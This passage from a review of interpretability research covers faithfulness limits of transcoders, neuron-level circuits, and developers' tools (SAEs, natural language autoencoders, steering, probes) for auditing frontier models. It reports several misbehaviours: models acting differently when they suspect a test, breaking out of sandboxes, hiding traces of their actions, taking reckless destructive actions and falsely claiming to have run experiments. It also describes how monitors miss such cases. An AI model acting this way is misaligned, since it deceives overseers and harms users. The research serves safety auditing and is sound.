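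For GPT-2, the gap between substitute and model was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The lower limits on the gap also rose, so the verifier's conservative estimates can't explain the trend. Errors were generally larger for transcoders, which have the harder task of imitating a computation.

Training with the verifier in mind reduced the proven upper limit for one GPT-2 autoencoder by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym.

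These limits apply to particular layers of particular substitutes, and they don't rule out a faithful explanation of a language model. The proofs don't yet cover cross-layer transcoders or whole models. An attribution graph also includes error terms that correct the substitute on the prompt being traced. But a reworded prompt has different error terms, so the correction is no reason to expect the same explanation to hold for the new prompt.

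### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids the substitute. Researchers had largely given up on this approach because they expected features to be spread over too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had measured the wrong thing.

Earlier work had compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which come after the down projection, the layer's final matrix. Unlike the neuron activations before that matrix, the output has no privileged basis. Suppose that changing "parent" to "parents" changes only one neuron's activation, by 2, and that the down projection multiplies this activation by the vector (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The difference is a single number before the down projection and (1.0, −0.6, 0.8, 0.2) after it, so a circuit made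 of output coordinates needs all four.

Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. The model had to choose between forms such as "is" and "are", including in sentences where another noun comes between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". They selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested them on 40 other pairs. Let m be the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Faithfulness is

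(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

Here "nothing" means that every candidate unit is set to its average activation. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 for nothing and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5 ≈ 0.94. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, and should be close to 0.

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The remaining gap closed when the researchers changed how they chose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the effect of small changes at several points between two inputs, and can be noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, holds attention weights, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear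 function fixed, much as Ameisen and colleagues do. It then scores each neuron as

(activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed one) × gradient of m

For example, if a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron scores 0.4. With this method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP simplifies the model only to choose the neurons, and the researchers tested the circuits in the unmodified model. The main results also held when they selected neurons without matched pairs of sentences.

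They then returned to the question about cities, states and capitals, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. A model from another company, studied with another method, appears to use the same intermediate step as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the step is less likely to be an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

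The 200 neurons are evidence against researchers' earlier conclusion that superposition must make circuits of neurons unmanageably large, but not against superposition itself. A circuit can be small even if all its neurons are polysemantic, because a narrow set of sentences may involve only one of each neuron's meanings. For example, if a task uses 20 features, each spread over 10 neurons, the circuit has at most 200 neurons, even though each neuron may also help represent dozens of features that don't occur in the task's sentences.

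A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues had also compared transcoder features with neurons, ignoring the neurons' weaker activations, and the transcoders did substantially better on automatic measures of interpretability. The two results are compatible because the number of units a task needs is separate from how easily someone can describe each unit. For a researcher who wants to find and change the cause of a known behaviour, neurons now look like a reasonable first choice, because using them doesn't require training a dictionary and avoids the error a dictionary introduces when it approximates the MLP layer.

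### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also change the model itself, as Anthropic tried in 2022 with softmax linear units. Barez and colleagues list several later versions of this idea, including training that makes features, attention or weights sparse.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the last of these routes in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are zero. A neuron that reads a 1,000-dimensional stream normally has 1,000 input weights. If only five are nonzero, a person can follow each one. The connections are also the same for every input, as in InceptionV1, although attention patterns still vary. Ladner and Althoff cite this work when they note that methods for finding circuits in a model itself do not yet scale to frontier models.

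A larger attempt makes only one part of the model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Guide Labs inserted a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final step that produces the logits. To train this layer, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them.

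Each token's logit is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. If a "contract law" concept adds 1.5 to a token's logit, "formal writing" adds 0.9 and the remainder adds 0.3, the total is 2.7. Suppressing "contract law" subtracts its 1.5 from the total and requires no separate approximation of the model.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that its effect on performance didn't grow over a thousandfold range of training compute, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results are the company's own, and it also defined the interpretability measures.

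The exact sum also covers only the last step. It shows which concepts raised a word's logit, but not how the transformer's ordinary attention and MLP layers computed which concepts apply. On the Dallas prompt, a concept for Texas might appear in the sum, but finding out how the model got from Dallas to Texas would still require circuit tracing.

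## What developers report from their newest models

A company deciding whether to release a model usually asks a narrower question than how the whole model works, such as whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Since 2025, Anthropic has reported analyses of such questions in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described related work in research papers.

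### Weakening the suspicion of a test

If a model can tell that it is in a safety test, its behaviour there may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. The transcript reveals this only when the model writes its suspicion down, so researchers also look for a direction that represents it. In the simplest version, they take the difference in means between texts that look like tests and texts that look like ordinary use, rescaled to length 1. They then weaken this direction v while the model runs:

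h′ = h − αv

If h has strength 3 along v and α is 2, a strength of 1 remains. The researchers rerun the safety tests with this change to see whether the model behaves worse.

Anthropic ran tests of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and again on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the main result, which is that inhibiting the representations modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than the tests suggested.

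The company also suggested, less worryingly, that asking "is this a test?" could be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would help in real use too. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to check. For example, researchers could weaken the same direction on genuine misuse attempts and see whether the model complies more often. He also notes that the steering made the model mention being tested less often but generally had little effect on its unstated awareness. Removing all suspicion could therefore have a larger effect than the one measured.

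The problem has grown since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's release, on 9 November 2026, of two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Behaviour alone can't show how much of that improvement depends on the model recognising the test. Anthropic says it draws on interpretability research for this question, along with training monitoring, transcript reviews and external testing.

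### Searching transcripts from training

Anthropic also used SAEs to look for problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 2026). The online notes *White-Box Interpretability* describe an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the output.

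Anthropic's researchers first used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline then periodically sampled transcripts from training, kept those where a feature's activation passed the 99th percentile, and grouped them for people to review. The search found two explicit cases of the model removing traces of its actions. The companion notes *Section 4b* also describe the pipeline. Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

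This use of SAEs avoids some of the weaknesses found in controlled tests. A feature that misses half the cases of deception can't be relied on to detect it, but a reviewer can still start with the cases it finds. The percentages of flagged transcripts, however, would be a poor measure of how common deception is, because the threshold selects the most extreme activations.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Clearer instructions would therefore probably not help, though they might if the actions came from a misunderstanding of the task's limits.

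### Models that describe activations

An SAE produces a list of features that someone still has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead takes the activation at one token and writes a description of it. As with other autoencoders, the idea is to compress the input and recover it. If V turns an activation h into text and R turns the text back into an activation, the error to reduce is

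‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The NLA replaces the SAE's fixed dictionary with ordinary language, so it can combine concepts that no dictionary entry covers. But reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee a true description. The two parts could come to use a phrase in a way that aids reconstruction but misleads a human reader, or the text could include plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in late 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about activations inserted into their input. Because they learn from examples with known answers, they are more like probes than SAEs, although they can take questions they weren't specifically trained on. In tests on open models, oracles recovered information that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that didn't appear in its input text.

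Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the fullest account of an NLA in use. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning and used the NLA to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic had also used an NLA for Claude Opus 5.

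Ten patterns emerged from this. In some cases, the descriptions suggested that the model represented a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In others, it reasoned at length about a harmful action, although the readout suggested that it had chosen before it began reasoning. It also took consequential actions that nobody had requested while representing the user as having approved them.

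In one example, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and pointing them towards a therapist and people they knew. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the NLA's output included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether this was a roleplay or consistency test, which gives the readout some independent support.

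In the other example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version had won decisively in its runs, though it had no tools for running code. The NLA described this as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The transcript already shows that the claim was false. The NLA's description adds evidence that the model represented the claim as false, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake. However, an activation can contain the information that no code tools were available even if the model has not concluded that it is inventing the experiment.

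Anthropic found no indicator of significant misalignment concerns in the ten patterns and said they were consistent with earlier models. It reports no intervention on these representations, so the examples don't show that the representations caused the behaviour. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot, so the final model may differ. In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The only check the card describes for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests is a review of transcripts, with no analysis of the model's internals.

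Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2026 that activation-reading tools gave agents no gain over transcripts alone when predicting what a model would do if the situation were different. The browser-game example suggests one way this could happen, since a capable reader can infer much of what the tool reports. Activations may still hold further information, but advocates of these tools now need to show that they improve an auditor's predictions, because even a vivid description of an activation is of limited use otherwise.

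### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens extends an older tool, the logit lens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the logit lens as using the unembedding matrix to decode intermediate states. It multiplies the residual stream h at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix U to get the scores Uh, as though the remaining layers did nothing. This works badly if later layers move the information to a different direction before the model applies U.

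A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each input number would change each output number. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), at Anthropic, averaged the effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts. In simplified form, the lens is

scores = UJ̄h

where J̄ is the average Jacobian from the middle layer to later states of the stream. Suppose the middle layer represents "France" along the first of two coordinates, with h = (2, 0), while the unembedding reads "France" from the second. The logit lens gives a score of 0. If later layers on average copy the first coordinate into the second, J̄h has 2 in its second coordinate, and the Jacobian lens gives a score of 2.

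Averaging also separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one prompt. A direction that raises "France" by 1 in every context has an average effect of 1, while one that raises it by 5 in only one context out of 100 has an average effect of 0.05. The lens thus finds concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize", even if the model never writes them on this occasion (the paper's phrase, quoted in Bownds (2026), *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). An attribution graph, in contrast, has to account for the particular prompt.

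The lens assumes, as older work did, that directions carry meaning and that researchers can learn about a component by following its linear effects to the logits. It doesn't need a learned dictionary, but it can only find things that words in the model's vocabulary can express, so it would be a poor tool for finding something like the curve that tracks line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gurnee and colleagues call the representations found in this way the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory that a small part of the brain's information becomes available for report, reasoning and flexible use while most processing stays automatic. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still held conversations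 normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions.

This is stronger evidence than reading out a concept, because the researchers intervened. But almost any damage to a model tends to make difficult tasks fail first, so the important comparison is with removing equally large components from outside the J-space. Anthropic reports that the J-space representations affect these tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

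Anthropic also published outside commentaries, which it introduces in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), helped develop the neuroscientific theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with the researcher Jack Lindsey, and the report changed partly in response. This exchange is useful scrutiny of the argument and experiments, but not a replication. The online article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so at least the technique isn't limited to Claude. The article adds that the findings neither show nor rule out subjective experience.

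### Personas and probes

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI investigated why training a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it misbehave generally. After fine-tuning on insecure code or incorrect advice in one field, GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used an SAE to look for features that were more active after fine-tuning than before. One of the most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters.

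Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. The researchers proposed monitoring such features as an early warning during training. A single direction with the predicted effects is enough to support their case, whether or not the SAE found the model's one true set of features. Researchers outside OpenAI then found a comparable direction in an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by subtracting average activations. Removing it reduced misbehaviour even in copies trained on different bad data.

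Google DeepMind has used simpler tools to detect misuse of Gemini, its main language model. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Gemini has already computed h in order to answer, so the probe adds very little work. A separate language model that checked every request would have to process all the text again.

Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks often failed on long ones. Averaging scores across a long prompt can hide a few high ones. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005, while the maximum is still 5. Probes designed to respond to the highest scores handled long prompts better, but they also needed varied training data to cope with other changes. Combining the probes with a language-model classifier, which can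 examine uncertain cases, gave the best trade-off between cost and accuracy. Google DeepMind reported in early 2026 that this work had informed probes deployed in public versions of Gemini.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat the analyses of Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini because the weights aren't public. For the Mythos 5.1 findings, Anthropic trained the model, the NLA and the investigator, and chose which examples to publish. The investigator might also share assumptions or blind spots with the model it examines. The cards do include unflattering findings, but readers can't calculate how often the method raised a false alarm or missed something.

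The replication on Qwen, an open model, makes it more likely that misalignment directions are a general phenomenon, but it can't confirm that a particular readout from Mythos 5.1 was correct. An outside team with access to Mythos 5.1's weights could test that readout by choosing its own transcripts, predicting what changing the activations will do, and then changing them.

### Practical tasks or complete explanations

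Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, and late that year it argued that the field should judge itself by practical tasks. The team had come to consider near-complete reverse engineering unpromising, given the progress so far. It recommended starting from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first. If prompting or a linear probe works, researchers don't need a dictionary or circuit. The team still supported exploratory research, provided that researchers eventually tested their insights on such tasks. It cited Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 as useful work that didn't require a full account of the model.

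Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious aim of understanding models mechanistically. He compared this to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing from what they show. He thought it would be most valuable when several explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might for a model that is hiding its aims. He also thought the field already had a good measure of progress, since researchers can check whether circuits are becoming both simpler and more faithful. Mechanistic understanding might also carry over to new architectures better than a method tuned to one practical task.

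Barez and colleagues treat the two as separate research orientations, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks. The practical approach has the better record on deployed models so far. A probe for cyber misuse is easy to check because people can label the requests. A probe for hidden aims is much harder to check because researchers would need examples where they already know what the model is hiding. They can train models to have known secrets, as in the work on activation oracles, but those secrets may be easier to find than secrets that arise on their own.
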